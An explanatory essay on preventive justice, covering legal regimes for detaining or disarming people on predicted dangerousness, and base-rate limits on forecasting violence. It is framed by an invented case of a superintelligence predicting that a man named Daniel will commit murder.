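# Preventive intervention against predicted harm before a person acts

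## What does it mean to act against a harm nobody has yet committed?

Preventive intervention is action taken against a person because of harm that person may do later. Most legal systems allow some of it. For example, judges hold defendants in custody before trial, and health officials quarantine people who carry dangerous infections. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about what could justify it, since it burdens people who have not yet done the harm it is meant to prevent. An artificial superintelligence that could forecast human violence accurately would make the argument much more urgent.

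An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. On Monday, such a system forecasts that a man called Daniel will kill his former partner on Friday. Daniel is sane and owns a gun, but as of Monday he has told no one and done nothing.

Because Daniel is sane, others cannot treat him as a patient too ill to decide for himself. He is a responsible agent, meaning he can understand reasons and act on them, so others can hold him to account. Because he has told no one, there is no threat to report and no accomplice to question. An intervener could, however, remove the gun. Four days is also long enough to try something milder than force, unlike in ordinary self-defence, where the attacker is already present.

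### Punishment and prevention

Suppose Daniel is sitting in a locked cell. Whether this is punishment or prevention depends on why he was put there, since the cell could be the same in either case. It is punishment if he is there for something he has done, and it then carries blame. If he is there because of what others expect him to do, it is prevention and, at least officially, carries no blame.

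Punishment and prevention have overlapping aims. Blackstone argued in his *Commentaries*, an eighteenth-century survey of English law, that punishments exist chiefly to prevent future crimes, by reforming the offender, making him unable to reoffend or frightening others. A judge who agrees will choose a sentence with future crimes in mind, but can only sentence someone for a past offence, and Daniel has committed none. Holding him would be preventive detention, which means locking someone up because of what others expect them to do. Prepunishment, which means punishing a person for a crime before it happens, is a stranger idea, best known from Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report".

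### From disposition to completed harm

Between a violent temperament and a dead body lie several stages, and criminal law ordinarily takes an interest only near the end.

| Stage | What it would mean for Daniel | Ordinary position in criminal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposition | He is the sort of man who might turn violent | No offence |
| Desire | He wants her dead | No offence |
| Intention | He has decided to kill her on Friday | No offence |
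| Preparation | He finds out when she will be at home | Usually no offence, with exceptions |
| Attempt | He fires at her and misses | Attempted murder |
| Completed harm | He kills her | Murder |

Monday's forecast fits any of the first three rows. Daniel may have already made up his mind, or he may only be angry. The idea may not even occur to him until Thursday, in which case the system has predicted an intention he does not yet have.

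In England an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence, and the courts have never found a firm rule for where preparation ends. *Preventive Justice* (Hulme, 2018) gives the traditional test as a "substantial step" towards the crime. Conspiracy and the offence of encouraging a crime apply earlier, but both involve a second person, and Daniel has told no one. Legislatures have also made some kinds of possession and preparation crimes in themselves, especially to deal with terrorism.

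One very old argument for requiring an act concerns evidence. In 1477 Chief Justice Brian remarked that no court could try a man's thoughts, since "the devil himself knoweth not the thought of man". Blackstone argued instead that it takes more wickedness to do a thing than to think of it, and that the law punishes an attempt less than the finished crime to encourage repentance up to the last moment, because "it never is too late to retract". He made an exception for treason against the king, where he thought the bare intention deserved the full severity of the law. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, defends some restraint of those who culpably intend harm, but she requires an act as well as the intention, because a state free to intervene on intentions alone could abuse the power.

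Better forecasting removes only Brian's reason. A man who has decided on Monday still has until Friday to change his mind, even if the forecaster is confident that he won't. Ferzan's worry is about the intervener, so knowing more about Daniel doesn't relieve it.

### Ways of stopping him

Someone who believes the forecast has a range of options. In rough order of how far they intrude on Daniel:

1. Talk to him. A friend, a counsellor or the system itself raises the matter, and he is free to walk away.
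2. Warn his former partner. She can change her locks or leave town. Daniel keeps all his liberties, but she carries the cost, and she hears something very damaging about a man who has done nothing.
3. Remove the gun.
4. Restrict his movements, with a curfew, an electronic tag or an order to stay away from her street.
5. Detain him until the danger has passed, whenever that is.
6. Alter his mind, by a drug or something more direct, so that he no longer wants to kill her.

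The legal scholar Slobogin ranks existing practices in this way. He uses "preventive detention" broadly, for any deprivation of liberty that a government bases on risk. His ranking runs from the police stop-and-frisk, through pre-trial detention and quarantine, up to the death penalty in places where dangerousness is a reason for imposing it.

The last place on Daniel's list is open to dispute, since many people might consider a painless pill that removed a murderous wish milder than months in a cell. The pill comes last here because the first five measures leave Daniel to make up his own mind, even when they stop him from acting. Coercion in the ordinary sense starts earlier on the list, with the gun.

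Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, offers another way to sort these measures, by whom they burden. Car locks and burglar alarms hinder only a person who is trying to break in, so using them accuses nobody. Airport security burdens people who have no criminal plans, but Duff thinks it may be acceptable if the burden is modest and falls on every passenger. He finds it more troubling when officials single out particular groups. By this test, new locks on the former partner's door are easy to accept, since they hinder Daniel only if he tries to get in. Taking his gun, or anything further up the list, burdens him whether or not he would ever have gone there.

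### The conditional forecast

Someone deciding whether to intervene needs a conditional forecast, which predicts what a person would do if nobody intervened. Suppose a forecaster says, "Daniel will kill her on Friday," but the police take his gun on Monday and the woman lives. The forecaster's sentence was then false, so it can't be quite what the forecaster means if anyone is going to act on it. The conditional forecast that Daniel would kill her if nobody intervened can be true even though the killing never happens.

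Some made-up numbers show how far the two can diverge. Say there is a 90 per cent chance that Daniel kills her if nobody intervenes, a 5 per cent chance if the police remove his gun, and an 80 per cent chance that the police will in fact remove it. The plain probability of a killing is then

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Both 90 per cent and 22 per cent are correct answers, but to different questions. Only the 90 per cent figure bears on whether to step in. If the police were certain to act, the plain forecast would fall to 5 per cent, and anyone who looked only at that number would conclude there was little to worry about.

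"If nobody intervened" should mean that neither the forecaster nor anyone relying on the forecast does anything, while everybody else carries on as they otherwise would. The forecast should therefore include the chance that Daniel's sister happens to ring him on Wednesday and calms him down, as well as the chance that he changes his mind on his own. If it left out the chance of his changing his mind, it would only describe his state on Monday, when it is supposed to predict what he will do on Friday.

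Each possible response also has its own forecast of how likely the harm would be if that response were taken. If a conversation would lower the risk from 90 per cent to 8, and removing the gun would lower it to 5, the case for removing the gun rather than talking rests on a difference of three percentage points. The 90 per cent figure alone is therefore a poor guide to what to do.

A successful intervention removes the evidence that would have shown whether a conditional forecast was right. In a murder trial, someone did fire the shot, even if the jury is wrong about who it was, but once the police have Daniel's gun, no event will show what he would have done with it. A false positive is a person who was forecast to do harm but would not have done it. From the outside, it looks the same as a success, because the woman is alive on Saturday in both cases.

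One way to avoid this problem is to stop asking what the person would have done. The Floud report, a British study of dangerous offenders, took a step in that direction by treating detention as justifiable where the finding of dangerousness was sound, whether or not the offender would have offended again. Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, counted this among the report's faults. It replaces a prediction about an act with a judgement about disposition (the first row of the table), and many people with violent dispositions never kill anyone.

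### Innocence and harmlessness

The presumption of innocence requires a court to treat a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights grants it to everyone "charged with a criminal offence". Göhlich (2018) stresses in *Preventive Justice* that the presumption is a decision about how to treat the accused until a judge rules, whatever the odds of guilt. Nobody has charged Daniel with anything, so on a strict reading the rule does not cover him, and he has less protection than a man on trial for murder even though he has done nothing.

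The presumption of harmlessness requires others to treat a person as no threat until they have sufficient ground to think otherwise. Duff reaches a similar conclusion by widening the idea of innocence. He argues that the presumption of innocence at trial concerns one specified past offence, but that citizens also owe each other a "civic" presumption that extends to future crimes in general. It would be odd to insist that a responsible person is innocent of past crimes while treating him as someone very likely to offend. Duff's presumption governs conduct, so private suspicion does not breach it. In his example, a man asks a stranger for directions and the stranger produces a weapon. The man is right to feel insulted, because he gave the stranger no reason to do so.

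An older version, which Duff cites from Jean Floud and Warren Young's 1981 book on dangerousness, is the right "to be presumed free of harmful intentions". This right covers only intentions, and a person with a deadly infection may mean well and still be a threat. Bottoms and Brownsword used quarantine to show that the Floud report's principles relied too heavily on intention. Daniel's case is the reverse of quarantine, since the only danger he poses depends on what he chooses to do.

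Whether Daniel keeps the presumption depends almost entirely on what counts as "sufficient ground". Duff holds that citizens are entitled to trust until they show, by their own conduct, that it is unwarranted. On that view Daniel keeps the presumption, because he has done nothing to show that he shouldn't be trusted. If an accurate forecast is sufficient ground by itself, he lost the presumption on Monday morning, although he had done nothing and didn't know he had lost it.

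### Preventive justice as a field

The phrase "preventive justice" goes back at least to Blackstone, who judged it "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". Sustained study of its limits is much more recent and owes much to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project*, which the criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner directed from August 2010 to July 2013. They believed that scholars had examined the justification of punishment at length but, outside counter-terrorism, had given little thought to what principles should govern coercive prevention. The project covered police stop-and-search, pre-trial detention, civil orders against antisocial behaviour, the indeterminate detention of "dangerous" offenders and public health confinement. It led to a volume of essays in 2013 and to Ashworth and Zedner's book *Preventive Justice* in 2014. The term now refers both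 to a state's use of coercion to avert future harm and to the study of the principles that should limit it.

Ashworth and Zedner saw a central paradox in preventive measures. States justify them in the name of security, yet they erode an older kind of security, that of the individual against the state. Still concerned in 2019, they published a review article on the rise of what they called the preventive state. Prevent Watch, a group critical of Britain's Prevent counter-terrorism programme, summarises the article as warning that increasingly coercive preventive laws threaten civil liberties.

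Göhlich thinks the whole project rests on a contradiction. A criminal charge concerns a past act and is either true or false, whereas a claim that someone is dangerous can be neither proved nor disproved, so in her view a court has nothing to decide. Part of her argument assumes that nobody can predict what a human being will do, and we set that assumption aside in Daniel's case. The rest is harder to dismiss, because if someone successfully acts on a forecast about Daniel, no later event will confirm it, however good the forecast was.

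### What a superintelligence changes

This literature is about states, which forecast badly and intervene clumsily. A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and a benevolent one would aim at the good of everyone affected, including Daniel. Its forecasts of what particular people would do could be accurate, though not necessarily certain, and it would have many ways to intervene that take almost no effort or resources. The limited number of police officers and cells has worked as a crude safeguard, because no force can follow every man somebody worries about. A system in daily contact with millions of people could speak to Daniel at the right moment, suggest that his sister call him, or find his former partner somewhere else to stay.

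Interventions that take little money or effort weaken the case for detention, since something gentler will usually be available. They also remove the main practical reason for leaving people alone when the risk is small. A 1 per cent chance of a killing would never justify a police operation, but it might seem to justify a message.

If a benevolent superintelligence can forecast violence accurately, may it act against Daniel on Monday, when he has done nothing? What degree of confidence, if any, would let it act while still treating him as someone who can choose otherwise?

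## When does the law already allow coercion on the strength of a prediction?

Courts, police and ministers already restrain many people because of what those people might do next. They must nearly always establish another fact first, such as a past conviction, a pending charge or a mental disorder. They must also meet a standard of proof, which is how confident they must be before acting against someone. From weakest to strongest, the usual standards are reasonable suspicion, the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence (an American standard) and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

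| Regime | What the decision-maker must predict | What else must be true | Standard of proof | Length and review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detention before trial, US federal law | No conditions of release would keep other people safe | A pending charge, for certain serious crimes | Clear and convincing evidence | Until trial; prompt appeal |
| Commitment of the mentally ill, US | Danger to self or others | Mental illness | At least clear and convincing evidence | Varies by state; must end when the illness or the danger does |
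| Commitment of sex offenders, Kansas | Further sexual violence is likely | A charge or conviction for sexual violence, plus a mental abnormality or personality disorder | Beyond reasonable doubt | Indefinite; yearly review |
| Detention after sentence, Germany | Further serious offences | Serious convictions; in retrospective cases, a mental disorder too | No separate standard; the court weighs the whole case with expert help | Indefinite; yearly review, more often after ten years |
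| Detention after sentence, Australian federal terrorism law | An unacceptable risk of a serious terrorism offence | A terrorism conviction | High degree of probability | Up to three years an order, renewable; yearly review |
| Preparing terrorism, UK | Nothing | Intention, plus some preparatory conduct | Beyond reasonable doubt | A prison sentence, up to life |
| Terrorism prevention notice (TPIM), UK | The public needs protection from the person | Past or present involvement in terrorism-related activity | The minister's reasonable belief | One year, renewable up to five; court review |
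| Gun-removal order, California | A significant danger that the person will injure someone with a gun | Nothing fixed, but the judge must consider recent threats and violence | Substantial likelihood at first; clear and convincing evidence after a hearing | 21 days, then one to five years; the person may ask each year for an early end |
| Gun ban during a domestic-violence order, US federal law | A credible threat to a partner or child | A court order against the person, after a hearing | Whatever state law sets for the order | As long as the order lasts |

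### Detention before trial

American judges traditionally refused bail to defendants who might flee. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 also let federal judges hold defendants because they were dangerous, and prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno, whom they accused of running the Genovese crime family. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the detention was regulation rather than punishment because Congress meant it to protect the public. He also relied on its limits: it applied only to people facing serious charges, they had a lawyer and a hearing, and another statute restricted how long they could wait for trial.

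In his dissent, Justice Marshall imagines a judge who finds a defendant dangerous on clear and convincing evidence and detains him, and a jury that then acquits him of the crime. Everyone agrees that the government must now release him, although the acquittal may not have made him any less dangerous. Marshall concluded that the charge could not justify the detention in the first place, and his example is hard to answer. Ferzan reads the ruling as letting a court use an indictment as evidence that the defendant will offend again. That may be a little harsh, because the judge also considers the defendant's history and the weight of the evidence. But Marshall was right that a charge is weak evidence about the future. It does more to limit who can be detained and for how long.

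### Mental disorder

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court had to decide how sure a state must be before it confines a mentally ill person indefinitely. The justices held that the balance of probabilities was too low a standard, but that the Constitution did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. One of Chief Justice Burger's reasons was the fallibility of psychiatry, which made him doubt that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous. He also thought that wrongly releasing a very ill person harms that person, whereas a guilty defendant only gains from being wrongly acquitted.

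Burger's first reason for accepting a lower standard was that nobody could meet the higher one. A forecasting system accurate enough to meet it would remove that reason and strengthen the case for requiring the higher standard.

Kansas requires proof beyond reasonable doubt before it commits a sex offender. Leroy Hendricks had abused children over several decades and told the court that only his death would guarantee that he never did it again. Kansas committed him as he was about to leave prison, and the Supreme Court upheld the commitment by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a finding of dangerousness is ordinarily not enough by itself, but that Kansas also required a mental abnormality that made the person unable to control himself. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court clarified that the state must prove serious difficulty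 in controlling behaviour, to distinguish such a person from an ordinary repeat offender.

The Court enforced the second requirement in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A Louisiana court had found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity, and sent him to a mental hospital. Doctors later concluded that he was no longer mentally ill, but would not vouch that he was safe. A narrow majority held that the state could not keep confining him for dangerousness alone.

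### Detention after a sentence

German criminal courts can order *Sicherungsverwahrung*, or preventive detention, to follow a dangerous offender's prison sentence. In 1986 a court convicted a man known as M. of attempted murder and robbery and ordered it for him. At the time, the law capped a first period of preventive detention at ten years. In 1998 the legislature abolished the cap, even for people already detained, so M. was not released when the ten years ended in 2001.

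The European Court of Human Rights found two violations in *M. v. Germany* (2009). It held that the 1986 conviction was not sufficiently linked to the extra years of detention, because M. would have gone free if the law had not changed. It also classed the detention as a penalty, which a state may not increase retrospectively, partly because he lived in a prison under much the same conditions as ordinary prisoners. In 2011, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the existing rules and told the legislature to create a system that offered real treatment and was clearly separate from prison.

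*Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) tested the new system. Ilnseher had murdered a woman in 1997, when he was 19. After he served his sentence, judges ordered further detention under a law that did not exist when he committed the crime. This time the Strasbourg court found no violation, because Ilnseher had a mental disorder and was being treated for it in a suitable centre. These facts distinguished his case from M.'s, and the ruling did not depend on psychiatrists having become better at forecasting.

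In Australia, a past conviction and a prediction of further serious crime can be enough to keep someone in prison after their sentence ends. Queensland introduced this kind of detention for sex offenders in 2003, and the High Court upheld it the next year in *Fardon v Attorney-General*. In 2010, however, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found Fardon's detention arbitrary. A 2016 federal law extended such detention to terrorism offenders, and a judge used it to keep Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who had led a terrorist cell in Melbourne, in prison after his 15-year sentence ended in 2020. The High Court upheld that law too, but in 2023 Australia's independent monitor of national security legislation recommended abolishing the detention orders and keeping only community supervision.

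### How likely is "likely"?

Most of these laws contain two thresholds that are easy to confuse, one for how probable the harm must be and one for how sure the court must be of that probability. Kansas sets the second very high but leaves the first vague, since the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that further violence is "likely". Washington State's equivalent law is clearer because it defines "likely" as more probable than not if the person goes free without conditions, which sets the first threshold at 50 per cent.

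New South Wales allows detention at a lower probability. Its law on high-risk offenders requires a high degree of probability that the offender poses an "unacceptable risk", but a court may find a risk unacceptable even when the offence is less likely than not. A judge who is almost certain that a man has a 30 per cent chance of committing a serious offence could therefore lawfully detain him. If judges detained a hundred such men and the 30 per cent figure was accurate, the "high degree of probability" requirement would not protect the roughly seventy who would have committed no serious offence if released.

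### Crimes of preparation

A legislature can avoid relying on predictions by making earlier conduct a crime. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism that one intends to commit or to help with. With that intent, buying a map can be enough. Hulme counts this among the farthest-reaching preventive offences, and points to an older offence that applies even earlier, possessing money with reasonable cause to suspect that it may be used for terrorism. In October 2026, police used section 5 to charge a man already accused of murdering the former politician Ann Widdecombe. They allege that he was also preparing acts of terrorism, including against Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK (Said-Moorhouse, 2026, *Man accused of murdering UK politician charged with preparing terror acts*).

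Under UK law, an act is terrorism only if it is meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport, and the authorities found no such cause behind the attack. A year later the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced an offence of preparing a mass killing with no ideological motive. She told the BBC that it would "close the gap" between people planning such killings and terrorists (*New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*).

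Parliament had not enacted that offence by 13 May 2026, when the government again promised it in a National Security Bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that a lone person who prepares for a mass-casualty attack without an ideology escapes the existing laws on conspiracy, attempts and terrorism. It also reports that 469 referrals to the Prevent programme in the year to March 2025 concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks and no other ideology, and that the quarterly number rose from 82 to 279 at the end of that year. UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) is a separate measure that covers bodies involved in threats from foreign powers. Ghazi's *What is Before Parliament?* (2026) notes that a new government under Andy Burnham took office over the summer, and it is unclear whether the promised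 bill has got any further.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to possess a blade with intent to use unlawful violence. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, police also gained a power to seize and destroy blades they find on private property. England has had a similar offence for guns since 1968. Anyone who possesses a firearm with intent to endanger life can go to prison for life, even if they never fire it. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Bentham* (1973) that the person need not intend to use it straight away.

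### Orders without a conviction

Governments that find the criminal law too slow can use civil orders, and the UK has done so heavily. From 2005, control orders let the home secretary restrict where a person lived, worked and travelled, what he owned and whom he met, if there were "reasonable grounds for suspecting" involvement in terrorism. Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) replaced them in 2011, though Ferzan sees little difference in substance. Both require some past or present involvement in terrorism, but not a conviction.

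The newest British examples come closer to acting on risk alone. The Crime and Policing Bill contained youth diversion orders to steer young people away from terrorism-related activity, according to Counter Terror Business's *Crime and Policing Bill reaches parliament*. The resulting Act will also let criminal courts impose a stalking protection order on a defendant they have just acquitted. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a note for police forces by the law firm DWF, listed this power as not yet in force. To impose the order, a court must still find that the person has carried out acts associated with stalking, but it can do so without a conviction.

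Ferzan thinks governments face a dilemma, because punishing very early conduct stretches the criminal law to cover people who might have changed their minds, while using civil orders avoids the protections that a criminal defendant would have. She defends a civil restraint for which a fact-finder would have to establish the intention, the act, and that the person plans to complete the crime. An agency would then supervise him, with regular reviews, until he no longer had the intention. She tentatively favours proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the UK requires for a TPIM.

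### Taking the guns away

Red flag laws let police, and in many states relatives, ask a judge for an extreme risk protection order, which removes a person's guns for a limited time. Connecticut passed the first such law in the United States in 1999. More than twenty states now have one, including Maine, where voters approved theirs in November 2025.

The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on gun-removal orders. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) concerned the federal ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence orders. Zackey Rahimi had assaulted his girlfriend and fired a gun as she fled, and a Texas court had found that he posed a credible threat to her. The justices held, eight to one, that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's physical safety. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the old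 surety laws, which Blackstone described as preventive justice. Under these laws, a magistrate could require a person likely to break the peace to post a bond, and jail him if he refused. *Rahimi* makes it likely that gun-removal orders are constitutional if they follow a proper hearing, but because Rahimi had already been violent, the Court did not need to consider whether the government may disarm someone who has not been violent.

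The evidence that gun-removal orders save lives is fairly good for suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation and Early Effects of Connecticut's Risk-Based Gun Removal Law*, studied 762 removals and estimated that they prevented one suicide for every ten to twenty. The researchers couldn't observe what would have happened without the removals, so they based the estimate on how deadly different methods are. Most people who attempt suicide with a gun die, and most who take an overdose survive. The researchers counted later suicides among the people who lost their guns, inferred how many had attempted suicide, and calculated how many more would have died with a gun available. The estimate depends on assumptions about who would have used a gun, but a later study of four states by Swanson and others reached a broadly similar figure.

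In *Effects of Risk-Based Firearm Seizure Laws in Connecticut and Indiana on Suicide Rates*, Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen (2018) compared Connecticut and Indiana each with a weighted mixture of states that had no such law. Gun suicides in Indiana fell by 7.5 per cent over ten years relative to the comparison. In Connecticut they fell by nearly 14 per cent once police began enforcing the law more actively, but a rise in suicides by other means offset the decrease. The evidence that the law saved lives is therefore stronger for Indiana than for Connecticut.

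The evidence is much weaker for homicide. Veronica Pear and colleagues (2022), in *Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California's Gun Violence Restraining Order Law*, found no detectable fall in gun violence in San Diego County, which used the orders more than most counties. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 Californian cases in which petitioners feared a mass shooting, and none took place. That is encouraging, but nobody knows in how many of the 21 cases a shooting would have happened without the order.

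The research closest to Daniel's case concerns the domestic-violence bans. *State Intimate Partner Violence-Related Firearm Laws and Intimate Partner Homicide Rates*, by Carolina Díez and colleagues (2017), compared states over 25 years. Killings of intimate partners were about 10 per cent lower in states that barred people under domestic-violence orders from having guns and made them hand over any they had. The true effect could be smaller, because states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. Most of the people who lost their guns had already given a court reason to act against them.

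### Exceptions to the pattern

Every regime in the table that can lock a person up requires a conviction, a charge, a mental disorder or an act of preparation. Among the milder measures, the Californian gun order most clearly requires none of these, and the older surety bond didn't either. Some laws outside the table also allow detention without any of them.

Denmark lets police detain people briefly to avert a danger to public order. In 2009 officers in Copenhagen held three football spectators for more than seven hours to stop them starting fights, and never charged them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), on strict conditions. The police must identify a specific offence, with a place, a time and victims, rather than rely on a belief that someone is generally dangerous. They must also show that the person would in all likelihood have taken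 part if they had not detained him.

Bavaria's police law permits custody to prevent an imminent crime or avert a danger to someone's life. A judge can authorise up to a month, extendable to two. In 2022 judges in Munich used this power to hold climate protesters who had blocked roads and said they would do it again.

India's constitution expressly allows preventive detention in peacetime, and the National Security Act of 1980 lets an official order it if "satisfied" that it is necessary to protect state security or public order. Detention can last up to twelve months without charge or trial. An advisory board must review the case within weeks, but the detainee has no right to a lawyer at the review.

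In Denmark and California, the authorities need less evidence of past wrongdoing, but they can act only briefly or in ways that leave the person at liberty. Bavarian law barely fits this pattern, and Indian law does not fit it. The pattern is therefore a choice that many legal systems have made, and a legislature can reverse it.

### Daniel on Monday

Most of these laws do not apply to Daniel. He faces no charge and has no conviction, disorder or political cause. The offence promised after Southport would cover mass-casualty attacks, but he would kill one person. The ban in *Rahimi* would first require a court order against him, and his former partner has no abuse or threat to report. Under California's *Tarasoff* ruling, a therapist who heard him threaten her might have a duty to protect her, but he has told nobody.

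Even India's law may not apply, because its courts distinguish a threat to public order from an ordinary crime against one person. The forecast fits the Strasbourg conditions much better, since it specifies the victim, the day and what he would do if not stopped. But a few hours in a Danish cell on Monday would not help, because he would be out before Friday. Bavarian police could hold him past Friday if a judge accepted that the forecast showed a real danger to her life.

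The law makes it much easier to take away Daniel's gun. In England, if he holds it on a certificate, the chief officer of police can revoke the certificate after concluding that he can't keep the gun without danger to the public. Daniel could appeal, but the police wouldn't need a judge's approval first. In California, a temporary order would last 21 days, well beyond Friday. The judge would have to consider recent threats and violence, and would find none. The judge would also have to find that milder measures had failed or would be inadequate, which is harder to show if a superintelligence could talk to him instead.

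The English offence of possessing a gun with intent to endanger life could apply to Daniel without any further act. If he forms that intention on Wednesday evening, with the gun in a cupboard, he commits a crime that carries a life sentence, and changing his mind on Thursday does not undo it. But prosecutors would have to prove the intention beyond reasonable doubt, and a forecast made on Monday might concern an intention he has not yet formed.

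## How accurately can harm by a particular person be predicted, and how would anyone check?

The forecast about Daniel matters only if it is likely to be right. Killing is so rare that a forecasting method can be right about almost everyone in a city and still be wrong about nearly everyone it identifies as a future killer.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If 50 of a city's 1,000,000 adults will kill somebody this year, the base rate (the share of a population that does the predicted thing in a given period) is 1 in 20,000. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for killers and non-killers alike, would flag about 50 killers. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,950 people, or about 10,000. The positive predictive value (the share of those flagged who would do the harm) would be about 50 in 10,050, or 0.5 per cent.

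The test misses very few killers, but it wrongly flags a small percentage of harmless people. Because almost everyone in the city is harmless, that small percentage amounts to many people.

| Share of killers the test finds | Share of harmless people it clears | Killers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | about 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
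| 99% | 99.9% | about 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 99% | 99.99% | about 50 | about 100 | 33% |
| 99% | 99.9995% | about 50 | about 5 | about 90% |

For nine flags in ten to be correct, the test can wrongly flag only five or six people in the entire city.

Bayes' rule gives the same result and is easier to apply to one person. The odds that someone is a killer, given some evidence, equal the odds before that evidence multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if he is a killer than if he isn't. For a random adult, the odds start at 1 to 19,999. Raising them to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent, takes evidence about 180,000 times as likely to come from a killer as from anyone else. A positive result on the 99 per cent test is only 99 times as likely. The forecast about Daniel is also for a particular day, and a random adult's chance of killing on a given day is about 1 in 7 million.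 The evidence would therefore have to be about 66 million times as likely if he will kill that day as if he won't.

The strength of independent pieces of evidence multiplies, so twenty-six of them, each twice as likely to come from a killer as from anyone else, would be enough to overcome the low base rate. But independent evidence is hard to find. Someone with a gun licence is already more likely to search for ammunition prices, for example, so the search adds little. A forecaster can also start from a narrower group with a higher base rate, such as men who have already threatened a partner. Daniel has threatened nobody, so a forecaster would have to rely almost entirely on other evidence.

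### The Baxstrom patients

A lawsuit led to one of the most informative tests of predicted dangerousness. Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence for assault ended in December 1961, but New York kept him in a secure hospital because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, partly by refusing him a jury trial on the question. The state then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to ordinary ones, even though psychiatrists had in effect predicted that all of them were dangerous.

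Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers at the state's mental health department, studied what happened to these patients. In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, Steadman (1973) reported that only 26 of the 967 returned to a secure hospital in the following four years. About a fifth of the patients he sampled had some record of assault, mostly inside the ordinary hospitals. Those hospitals discharged 121 of the sampled patients into the community, where they spent two and a half years on average. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanours.

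The psychiatrists seem to have been able to rank patients by risk to some extent, but to have greatly overestimated how dangerous the Baxstrom patients were as a group. Steadman also looked at 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Only 6 per cent had a recorded assault, against 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients, though the approved patients were about ten years older, which probably explains some of the gap. The results may not apply to younger offenders, since the Baxstrom patients were 47 on average and had spent about 14 years in secure hospitals.

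Steadman and Cocozza then searched for a rule that would have done better. Of 98 discharged patients, 14 later behaved violently. Their rule selected the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a fairly serious criminal record, including 11 of the 14 who were later violent. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of them did nothing violent. Counting the three violent patients it missed, the rule made 28 errors, compared with 14 for predicting that nobody would be violent. This count gives a missed assault and a needless detention the same weight, although they are not equally bad.

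### Risk tools and the Chicago model

By the late 1980s psychiatrists were turning from unaided judgement to structured tools, which score a person on a fixed list of factors such as age and past violence. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. A median of 41 per cent of those whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9 per cent of those rated as low risk.

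The 41 per cent figure is far higher than 0.5 per cent mostly because of whom the tools were assessing. In the typical sample, about 32 per cent of people offended violently, and a rating of moderate or high risk raised that probability to only 41 per cent. The tools flagged 92 per cent of the people who became violent but rated only 36 per cent of the rest as low risk. With those error rates, they would flag 46 of the 50 killers in the imaginary city, along with about 640,000 other people. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

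A later review that Fazel also worked on, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), covered 50 studies of patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Most of the studies reported only one measure of accuracy, the area under the curve. This is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later offended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For violent reoffending, the four tools with enough good studies had values between 0.64 and 0.72.

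This measure tests only whether a tool ranks people correctly. A tool is calibrated if its forecasts come true as often as it predicts, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of forecasts made at 70 per cent come true. Ogonah and colleagues found that only one of the 50 studies had reported calibration. Anyone deciding what to do about Daniel needs it, because otherwise "90 per cent" is just a high score. But calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who gave every adult in the city a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone identify who is more likely to kill.

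A model built from Chicago police records does well at ranking and calibration. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained it to predict who would be shot. They tested it on 327,181 people over an 18-month period not used in training. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 per cent) suffered gunshot wounds or died, about 106 times the rate for the whole city. The predicted risks also closely matched the actual rates, overall and for different racial groups.

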